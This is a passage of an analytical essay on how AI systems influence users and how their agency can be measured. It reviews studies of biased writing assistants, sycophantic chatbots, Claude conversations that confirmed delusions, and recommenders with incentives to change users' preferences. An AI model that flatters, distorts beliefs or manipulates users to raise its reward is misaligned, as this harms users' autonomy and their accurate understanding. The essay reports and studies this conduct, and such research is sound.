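Several experiments have tested influence that people did not ask for. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 participants to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept its words one at a time with the tab key. For one group, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and for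 the other, why it is bad.

Separate judges then rated the opinions in the texts, and the participants answered a survey about their own views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion. "Twice as likely" does not give the effect in percentage points, since a rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings.

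The experiment was designed to test what such an assistant could do, and it probably overstates what an ordinary one does, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias. In early trials, the model tended to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to bring the suggestions back to the intended view. Without that instruction, an assistant might have agreed with many of these people. The researchers point out, however, that a language model may also acquire opinions by accident, and that its users and developers may both fail to notice them.

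Later work makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one topic. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, whose writing and attitudes in a later survey again moved towards the AI's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or one-eighth of the scale's range. As with the health plans, this average could mean that everyone moved a little or that some people moved a lot.

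Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the effect was consistent across political topics and among participants of all leanings, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent it. According to Digital Watch, the researchers' explanation is that people in effect write the biased views themselves, which can change what they believe. Participants could reject a suggestion just by continuing to type, but Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, the researchers' explanation is incomplete, and reading a suggestion may be enough to bring one side's arguments to mind.

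### Flattering replies and willingness to apologise

The man with the resignation letter was influenced in a different way, by approval of something he already wanted to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested the effects of approval in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot either to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do or to be much less approving.

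Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Compared with disapproval, approval raised their sense of being in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the experiment with real ones. It lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. The experiment with real conflicts is the closest to the man's situation, and it produced the smallest effects, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about invented ones, or because their opinions of them are already more settled.

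Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. By the reasoning used for the health plans, at least half of the people who did not apologise after an approving reply would have done so after a disapproving one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and a letter written for an experiment is easier to write than a real apology.

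The experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, not the effect of approval compared with no advice. Much of that difference could come from a disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise when they would otherwise have let the matter drop.

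In one experiment, an AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but approval changed both groups' judgements about equally. A friendlier tone also made no significant difference. Participants rated the approving replies as better, which is a concern for companies that train on ratings.

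In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which way the system would lean, but they did not instruct it to change anyone's mind. By contrast, Sabour and colleagues ran an experiment with 233 participants in which the system was designed to steer them. Such results help estimate what a system could do for someone who wanted to exploit it, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary chatbot has a similar effect by accident.

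### The 1.5 million Claude conversations

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper lists Sharma and McCain as researchers at Anthropic and both co-authors as affiliated with the University of Toronto. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate (reality distortion), or moves their value judgements (value judgement distortion) or actions (action distortion) away from their own values.

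Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in one in 1,300 of the conversations, and severe potential for action distortion in one in 6,000. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* wrongly reported these as the rates at which conversations "led to reality distortion" and to action distortion. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the researchers could not directly confirm harm.

The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate transcripts from "none" to "severe" after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant ones. For reality distortion, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. For action distortion, it meant that the user had handed over many decisions in several areas of life. The ratings are based on what the user and Claude wrote, so a conversation could be rated "severe" even if the user believed none of it.

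The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred. For beliefs, these included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and reports of acting on a false idea. For actions, they were mainly expressions of regret, for instance from people who sent a romantic message that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me".

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
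|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | about 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Action | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |

The researchers looked for the signs in the last column in conversations with moderate or severe potential, so that column is not a subset of the middle one, and signs of action distortion could be slightly more common than severe potential for it. Among those conversations, signs of reality distortion appeared in roughly one in ten and signs of action distortion in about one in fifty.

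Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to write about it. The figures could also be too high. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have been convinced already, and someone who regrets a message that Claude drafted might have sent a worse one unaided. The ratings themselves could also be wrong in either direction. The researchers report that more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as matching "severe".

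The study's main limitation here is that it has no comparison group, so it does not show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude, or with a version that questioned them more. Many arrived with a theory or a plan and wanted support for it. Anthropic emphasises that users actively sought these answers, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to them. Although they did not ask to be misled, their eagerness makes it harder to tell how much Claude's agreement added. Someone who was equally certain of a conspiracy before and after the conversation may have an alarming transcript even though Claude had no effect on their belief.

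The study is better evidence of how often the conditions for harmful influence arise. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. In the study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Estimating how much difference Claude made in such conversations would require an experiment, and Anthropic lists randomised trials among the work still to do.

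### Large effects without much agency

A large effect on people's decisions is not a reliable sign of a capable agent. Suppose that 500 of a company's 1,000 employees would join its pension scheme if they had to tick a box, and that 850 stay in when the box is ticked in advance. Ticking the box by default raises membership by 35 percentage points. Now suppose that the company leaves the box empty and sends an adviser to talk to every employee, and that 560 join. The adviser raises membership by 6 points. She has an aim, listens to objections and changes her argument when it fails. The ticked box can do none of this, but its effect is almost six times as large.

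These numbers are invented, but the experiments found similar patterns. Jakesch and colleagues compare their writing assistant to a default, because it makes some views easier to express than others. According to Digital Watch, biased suggestions also shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, although an argument is a more obvious attempt to persuade. In the experiments on flattery, a fixed reply to an imagined conflict had a larger effect than eight rounds of conversation about a real one. That comparison is weaker because both the type of conflict and the type of reply differed.

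The size of an effect depends heavily on how many people encounter the system, how settled their opinions were and how much trouble it would be to choose differently. None of these is a capacity of the system. Robustness is a slightly better clue to its capacities, because an adviser who adapts her argument can succeed with many kinds of people. But a default can be just as robust because most people don't change it. Telling the two apart requires looking at how each produces its effect, especially whether it responds to the person it is influencing.

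## How much of an agent the system is

A recommender shows the student different clips as her viewing changes, while a box that an employer has ticked in advance stays ticked no matter who reads the form. That is a reason to call the recommender more of an agent than the box. Some writers think agency doesn't come in degrees, and they disagree about which of the two AI systems are agents.

### Two yes-or-no answers

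Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues explain in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). We can reason from its physical properties, its design, or the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. Dennett calls the third way the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by tracing its code, but it is much quicker to assume that it wants to capture her queen and will find a good way to do so. Dennett considers a system an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well.

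The stance has to improve prediction, or everything would count as an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a pocket calculator. Saying that its goal is correct arithmetic doesn't help predict what it does, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring. By contrast, someone who knows only that the recommender favours long sessions can predict that it will show the student more cliffhangers if she stays for them, and something else if she starts to skip them.

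In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) denies that current AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. He thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that people set an AI system's goals from outside and that the system behaves deterministically except where developers have built in randomness. He therefore regards AI systems as complex tools, and he warns that calling them agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

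Rehak's warning is sensible, but some of his reasons are weak. An employee whose manager sets her sales target still acts for reasons when she works out how to meet it. Rehak attributes unplanned behaviour in digital systems to complex randomness or error. The student's late night came from neither, since training on watch time reliably favours clips that keep people watching. Rehak's strongest condition is probably conscious decision, which a recommender gives no sign of meeting. But if the definition requires consciousness and responsibility, it excludes both the ticked box and the recommender and does not capture how they differ.

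Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook definition covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them, which includes a thermostat. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends a narrower definition, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". It was up to the student whether to close the app, but it would be odd to say that it was up to the recommender whether to be a system that lengthens sessions.

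### Agency as a profile

Several recent accounts use an agential profile, which describes how far a system has each of several properties linked to agency, instead of simply classifying the system as an agent or not. Chai and Railton propose seven properties: representing the environment, having goals, predicting the value of different behaviours, choosing between them, planning, learning from unexpected outcomes, and doing all this without outside control.

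Chai and Railton give a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as examples of agents with low profiles. The larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as people remember how limited they are.

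Dung uses five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a more demanding form:

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means aiming for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them when something disturbs them. Bacteria do this. The demanding form involves working out the expected value of possible actions from separate representations of what they lead to and how good that would be.
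- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting. Animals have it, and ChatGPT does not, because it does nothing until someone sends it a message. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another person's help.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to means and ends, so that the system pursues something now because it will be useful later.
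- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung suggests that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result.

The two forms of goal-directedness apply to different designs of recommender. One might learn only that showing cliffhangers late at night tends to raise the score. Dung would call this habitual control, because the system has learned the value of an action without representing its outcome. Another might predict how long the student would stay after each possible clip and choose the clip with the longest predicted stay. Both designs could show the student the same videos.

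Dung reports an argument by Patrick Butlin that a system of the forecasting kind already acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. Dung replies that this shows only the demanding form of goal-directedness, because philosophers usually expect an agent's reasons to be reasons for the agent itself. Some recommenders could meet the standard account of agency introduced earlier if Butlin is right, but on Dung's view they would also need something like reflection, which no one has shown that they have.

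*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) presents an account designed for regulators. It grades each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity (how many subgoals the system can break a task into and balance) and generality (how many kinds of task it can handle). The efficacy grade depends on how much control the system has and the kind of environment it acts in. With the same control, a system scores one level higher in a "mediated" environment, where it affects the world only through people, than in a simulation, and one level higher again in the physical world.

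Dung disagrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel about whether influence that passes through a person's decision counts as efficacy. Dung holds that a language model without added tools lacks even minimal efficacy, because it only produces text on which someone else may act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the original ChatGPT a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence people's thinking and decisions. They add that efficacy rises sharply when a company builds a system into services with hundreds of millions of users.

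Their approach suits a regulator who wants to estimate risk, but it counts the size of a system's influence as part of its agency. A chatbot would become more of an agent by gaining subscribers, even if nothing about the model changed. Dung's approach separates agency from the size of influence, but it has the awkward consequence that a system whose advice everyone followed would have no efficacy at all. Dung accepts a similar result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. He rates them high on every other dimension but holds that they lack efficacy.

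### A video recommender, dimension by dimension

Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* gives the most detailed profile of a system like the student's. Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers associate with agency, and combined them into eight dimensions. He then applied these to a neural network that developers have trained to maximise watch time by choosing videos on a platform like YouTube.

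| Dimension | Recommender's score | Crook's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training has fitted all its choices to one measurable objective |
| Structural coherence (parts working together) | High | Developers often train the whole network at once towards that objective |
| Learning | Fairly high | It learns complex preferences from sparse data, but it needs more examples than animals do and cannot transfer what it learns to different tasks |
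| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adjusts to each user and to a changing catalogue, but cannot invent new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It chooses videos without supervision, but only when a user's activity prompts it |
| Temporal coherence (coordinating earlier and later actions) | Low to moderate | It can plan a series of recommendations, but has no memory that would give it a lasting identity |
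| Reflexivity (reflecting on goals and reasons) | Very low | It has no machinery for examining its goals |
| Embodiment | Very low | It runs on hardware, but has no body to move or maintain |

Crook acknowledges that these scores are rough judgements. The high score for goal-directedness is also less secure than it looks. Crook defines the property as reliably bringing about particular states across varied contexts, but his evidence is mainly how developers trained the system. Training towards an objective makes this behaviour likely but does not guarantee it, especially for users unlike those in the training data. To test this, someone would have to observe whether the recommender still lengthens sessions when the catalogue or audience changes.

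Crook compares the profile with rough sketches for a bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot, and finds that its shape matches none of them. He thinks this mismatch creates risk, because calling such a system a "tool" or an "agent" leads people to expect the wrong things of it.

### Agents that people fail to notice

Crook's argument depends on a distinction between recognising an agent and negotiating its agency. He uses "recognition" to mean a quick, unconscious judgement of the kind developmental psychologists study in infants. Research suggests that people recognise an agent when they see some combination of a body, self-propelled movement, persistence over time and behaviour that reliably reaches a goal.

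Negotiating a system's agency means continuing to achieve one's own goals while dealing with it. Crook imagines a runner who meets a stray dog. If it growls, the runner can take another route. The dog's body and its ability to move unprompted make it both threatening and easy to notice. An agent can also be hard to deal with because of properties that are difficult to see, such as how fast it learns, how flexibly it behaves and how well its parts work together.

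In animals and people, the visible and hidden properties usually occur together, but the recommender has mostly the hidden ones. The two groups overlap, as Crook says, because goal-directedness both helps people recognise agents and makes agents harder to deal with. But the student has little chance of noticing the recommender's goal-directedness, because she sees one list of videos at a time and never the lists it would have shown her if she had behaved differently.

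Being hard to deal with is a problem only if the system works against the person. Crook calls system A adversarial towards system B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. These are goals that a person chooses on reflection and pursues over time, such as health or a career. A person's behaviour goes against such a goal if

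P(goal achieved | what she did) < P(goal achieved | a reasonable alternative).

If stopping at midnight gives the student an 80% chance of being rested for her morning exam, and watching until three gives her a 30% chance, then watching until three goes against her goal of being rested. Crook needs higher-order goals because the obvious alternative is to infer what people want from what they do. By that standard, the student preferred videos to sleep because she kept watching, and an app could work against her only by coercing her.

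A system can meet this definition without being hostile or representing the student's goals at all. Whether it is adversarial depends on the person and the time, so the same recommender is not adversarial towards someone who is on holiday and happy to watch all night. The definition is also broad. A bakery that tries to maximise sales would be adversarial towards a customer on a diet, even if all it does is put bread in the window.

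### Compulsive watching as a test case

Crook proposes four conditions under which a system's profile as a whole helps to explain a harm, and he applies them to digital addiction:

1. The person comes to harm by acting against her higher-order goals while using the system.
2. The system is adversarial towards her in the sense just defined.
3. Without the system's agential properties, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.
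4. If she had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.

The evidence of harm is fairly good. Crook cites research in which many users report spending more time than they would like on platforms that use AI to organise content. He also cites a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health, but this is weaker evidence because people who are already unhappy may use these platforms more.

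It is harder to check whether the systems are adversarial, since companies often keep secret the measures they train these systems on. Crook infers from the advertising business and from technical research that recommenders behave as though they maximise something correlated with time spent. If a user is already watching more than she wants to, any such measure rises as she acts against her goals by watching more.

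The evidence that agential properties cause the harm doesn't rule out other causes. Crook cites one study that links recommender systems to excessive use of video sites and another that links personalisation to addictive use of social media. He considers goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible explanation for these links. But a list of the week's most popular clips with autoplay might also keep people up late, and it would have almost none of these properties. A better test would randomly assign people to a recommender that learns from them or to a fixed list with the same videos and autoplay, then compare how often each group stays up later than it meant to.

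Crook admits that the recognition condition is the most contentious. His evidence comes from experiments in which people responded differently to the same system depending on how researchers described it, for instance as "AI" or as "a computer program". He calls this evidence "merely suggestive". The experiments concerned system failures and automated decisions, so they don't show that viewers who recognised an agent would go to bed earlier.

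The flattery experiments count against the condition, because approval swayed people about as much when they thought a human had written the reply. Believing they were dealing with an agent did not protect them. Perhaps they had no reason to be cautious, because the adviser seemed to be on their side. Crook's mechanism requires people to suspect that a system may be working against them, which is more than recognising it as an agent. His tentative proposal that the law might require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agential system may therefore not be enough to make users cautious. A notice that the app arranges videos to lengthen visits would be more informative, though warnings about biased writing assistants did not stop attitudes from shifting.

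### Measuring goal-directedness

Crook's scores are based on judgement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to measure one dimension numerically. It defines a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that people can predict the system's behaviour well by assuming it is pursuing that goal. It represents the goal with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

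Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave at every level of competence, from moving at random to never making a mistake, while assuming as little else about it as possible.
2. Choose the level that best predicts what the real mouse does. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8.
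3. Compare this model's predictions with those of a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each assigned to the move the mouse made.

For this mouse, the model's average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin's average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

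The score is also lower when a goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a small grid to a goal area, which they enlarged from one square to four. Optimal behaviour then scored lower for that goal, because more routes led to the area and reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

The method can also search a range of possible utility functions and report the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. The result still depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. Almost any system with fixed responses looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. A system can also score low because nobody measured the outcome it was pursuing.

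The score also can't distinguish between goals that always go together. Suppose the video app repeatedly chooses between two clips and 80% of the time picks the one that will keep the student watching longer. Its score for watch time is 0.19, like the mouse's. If that clip is always the one that makes her go to bed later, the app's score for late bedtimes is also 0.19. To tell the two goals apart, a researcher would have to change the situation so that watching longer didn't delay her bedtime, and see whether the app's choices changed.

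Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, since each may predict the same movements. One could similarly ask whether the recommender's goal is a long session tonight or many sessions over a year. They also object that the method treats the system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. The student does respond, for example by avoiding a series she knows will keep her up, and the recommender then learns from what she avoids. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that models of this mutual influence quickly become too complex to compute.

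These objections show that a score depends on both the system and the description of its possible goals. The scores can still be useful, because some descriptions predict far better than others. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and stress that a low score doesn't prove a system has no goal. The practical limits may matter more for now. Computing the score requires running alternative systems in the same environment, which here would mean testing several recommenders on real viewers. The published experiments used only a small simulated grid.

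### Whether a profile adds up to one score

The four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel publish show what goes wrong if we add the dimensions together and say that one system is 40% more of an agent than another. They do not include the last column, which is a simple total.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
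| ChatGPT-3.5 (text only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The car scores slightly higher than Claude. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. Nothing about agency determines the right weights. The levels also only rank systems. A system at level 4 is more autonomous than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as autonomous, and one step in autonomy need not equal one step in efficacy.

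Another problem is that the dimensions overlap. Crook lists "unity-of-purpose" under both goal-directedness and structural coherence, so adding up his scores would count it twice. Some properties also seem to be required for agency rather than just adding to it. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, something that pursues no goal is not an agent, however high its other scores.

Some systems can be compared without combining their scores into a total. Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions and higher on three, so it is more of an agent in this scheme whatever the weights. AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 can't be ranked this way, because AlphaGo is more autonomous and ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on the other three dimensions. Dung concludes that it may not always be meaningful to ask which of two systems has more agency.

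### Whether attributions of agency are arbitrary

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices made before judging it. They use four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it encounters. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on one such choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

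The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a choice. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person uses to explore the world can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. The choice of goal is even less constrained, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves exactly like one whose goal is 20 degrees. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program with a fixed rule for every input changes its output when the input changes, but it never changes the rule.

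Different definitions of an agent can lead to opposite conclusions about the same device. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to adjust when its actions start to have different consequences, which excludes a thermostat. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a thermostat is an agent.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the result need not be arbitrary once someone has chosen a frame. A passenger sitting on a train can be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat. The comparison with physics is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim. Two people who disagree about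 an AI system's agency may therefore find it hard to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame.

The purpose of the question often narrows the choice of where to draw the system's boundary. The boundary around the student's recommender could enclose only the ranking network as it runs tonight, or also the software that keeps retraining it, or even the engineers and managers who decide what to train it for. The network cannot reconsider its goals, but the company can, as YouTube did when it changed its target from clicks to watch time. A viewer who wants to know whether skipping cliffhangers will work needs the narrower boundary, because she is dealing with the network. A regulator who wants the goal to change needs the wider one, because it includes the people who can change it.

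Evidence can also favour one frame over another. Dennett's test suggests choosing the frame that predicts or explains most, and Abel and colleagues mention this as one principle that researchers could develop. We can predict how a recommender will respond to a new viewer by saying that it favours long sessions, whereas saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Dung, who follows Dennett, adds that such predictions succeed because of objective patterns, even though an observer has to adopt the intentional stance to see them.

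### The chatbot's profile

The chatbot that praised the man's plan to resign has a different profile from the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 are a reasonable starting point, because this chatbot also only writes text. Its autonomy is 2, since it composes its replies alone but needs a person to start the conversation and check what it produces. Its efficacy is also 2, because the man has to send the letter himself.

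Crook doesn't score chatbots, but his dimensions show where this one differs from the recommender. The chatbot is more flexible, because it can discuss the man's savings, draft his letter or rehearse the conversation with his employer. Its temporal coherence is probably higher within a single conversation, because it can refer back to what he said. What carries over to the next conversation depends on whether the company has given it a memory. Its learning is similarly limited, since Miehling and colleagues describe language models as adapting to a conversation's context without changing their internal parameters. The chatbot can respond to the man's doubts tonight, but it won't learn from what happens to his business unless the company trains it on such outcomes.

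Goal-directedness is the hardest score to assign. The recommender's developers trained it towards one number, whereas OpenAI combined several reward signals for ChatGPT. Within the conversation, it may be most useful to predict that the chatbot will do what the man appears to be asking for. That would explain both the praise and the letter without giving the chatbot a goal of getting him to resign. A simple check would be whether it praised him as warmly for deciding to stay.

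Reflexivity is also uncertain. If asked why it called the plan courageous, the chatbot, unlike the recommender, could write a thoughtful paragraph about risk and self-respect. But the same process generates that paragraph, which may not describe what produced the praise. Dung's standard requires a system to reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, and fluent writing about reasons doesn't establish that. Even a good score on reflexivity wouldn't amount to moral agency, which involves being a fitting target of blame.

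Crook describes how viewers may overlook the agency of a recommender, but a chatbot answers in ordinary language, and people readily treat it as a person. Rehak recalls that in 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was astonished when people attributed empathy and personality to it. The man may similarly take "courageous" as the judgment of someone who has thought about his life. Crook accepts that people can misperceive an AI system's agency by overestimating it as well as by underestimating it.

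Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change even if its underlying model doesn't. If the company connected the chatbot to the man's email account, it could send the resignation letter as well as write it, and its autonomy and efficacy would rise towards the levels of Claude with tools. Its praise would be no more persuasive than before, but he could no longer count on a last chance to change his mind before the letter went out, unless the company required the chatbot to ask him first.

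## Accident, function, incentive and intention

A recommender can be highly goal-directed without aiming at all to change its viewers. Two recommenders might both keep the student up until three in the morning. One does so because she enjoys the clips that suit its target, and the other because clips that weaken her ability to stop earned a higher score in training. If developers removed those clips from the second recommender, they should expect further training to favour others with the same effect.

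### From side effect to intention

An influence is a side effect if it plays no part in explaining why the system behaves as it does. Suppose most of the applicants the hiring tool ranks highest come from one university, and the manager gradually comes to think better of it. Nothing in the tool's training depended on her opinion, so it would have ranked the applicants the same way if her opinion had never changed.

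A function is an effect that explains why a design exists or persists in its present form. Suppose the video company tries twenty screen layouts and keeps the one with the longest sessions. Nobody at the company has noticed that this layout covers the phone's clock, so viewers lose track of time and stay longer. Making viewers lose track of time is therefore a function of the layout, although no person or program aimed at it.

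A training setup creates an incentive to influence users when changing them would raise the system's reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that developers score on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. A system can also have an incentive and never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions limited data, too little training and low capacity as possible reasons. The paper also points out that a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, in which case looking only at its reward would not reveal the cause.

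A system pursues an influence as a means if it produces the influence because of what the influence leads to. For example, a recommender might show a man angry political videos because they will make him click more next week.

An intention, as defined earlier, is a commitment that explains and guides what an agent does. For example, a fundraiser who has decided to make a donor feel guilty watches the donor's face and tries another story if the first one doesn't work. Whether any AI system has intentions in this sense is disputed. The formal definitions below mostly concern the weaker idea of pursuing something as a means or an end.

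### The adaptation test

One test of whether an effect explains a system's behaviour is whether the system would behave differently without it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as something that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

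Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice will head left. This shows that the mouse's choice depends on where each direction is likely to take it.

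A further experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making the chance of getting cheese the same in every square. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

The system needs a chance to learn about the change. A network whose training has ended usually cannot adapt, so Kenton and colleagues would not generally call it an agent, though they would apply the word to the network and its training process together. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before, but designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Applying the test to the student's recommender therefore means considering what training would have produced if cliffhangers did not make it harder to stop watching.

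Other researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the model is built. If developers build it from past clicks, it reflects how past users changed in response to what they saw. If those users had reacted differently, the predictions would be different, and so would the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system may therefore still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

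### A two-day recommender

A hypothetical recommender shows a user one video a day for two days, and its reward is the number of clicks. A moderate user clicks a calm video with probability 0.6 and a provocative one with probability 0.5. Seeing one provocative video hooks him, even if he doesn't click it. He then clicks provocative videos with probability 0.9 and calm ones with probability 0.4.

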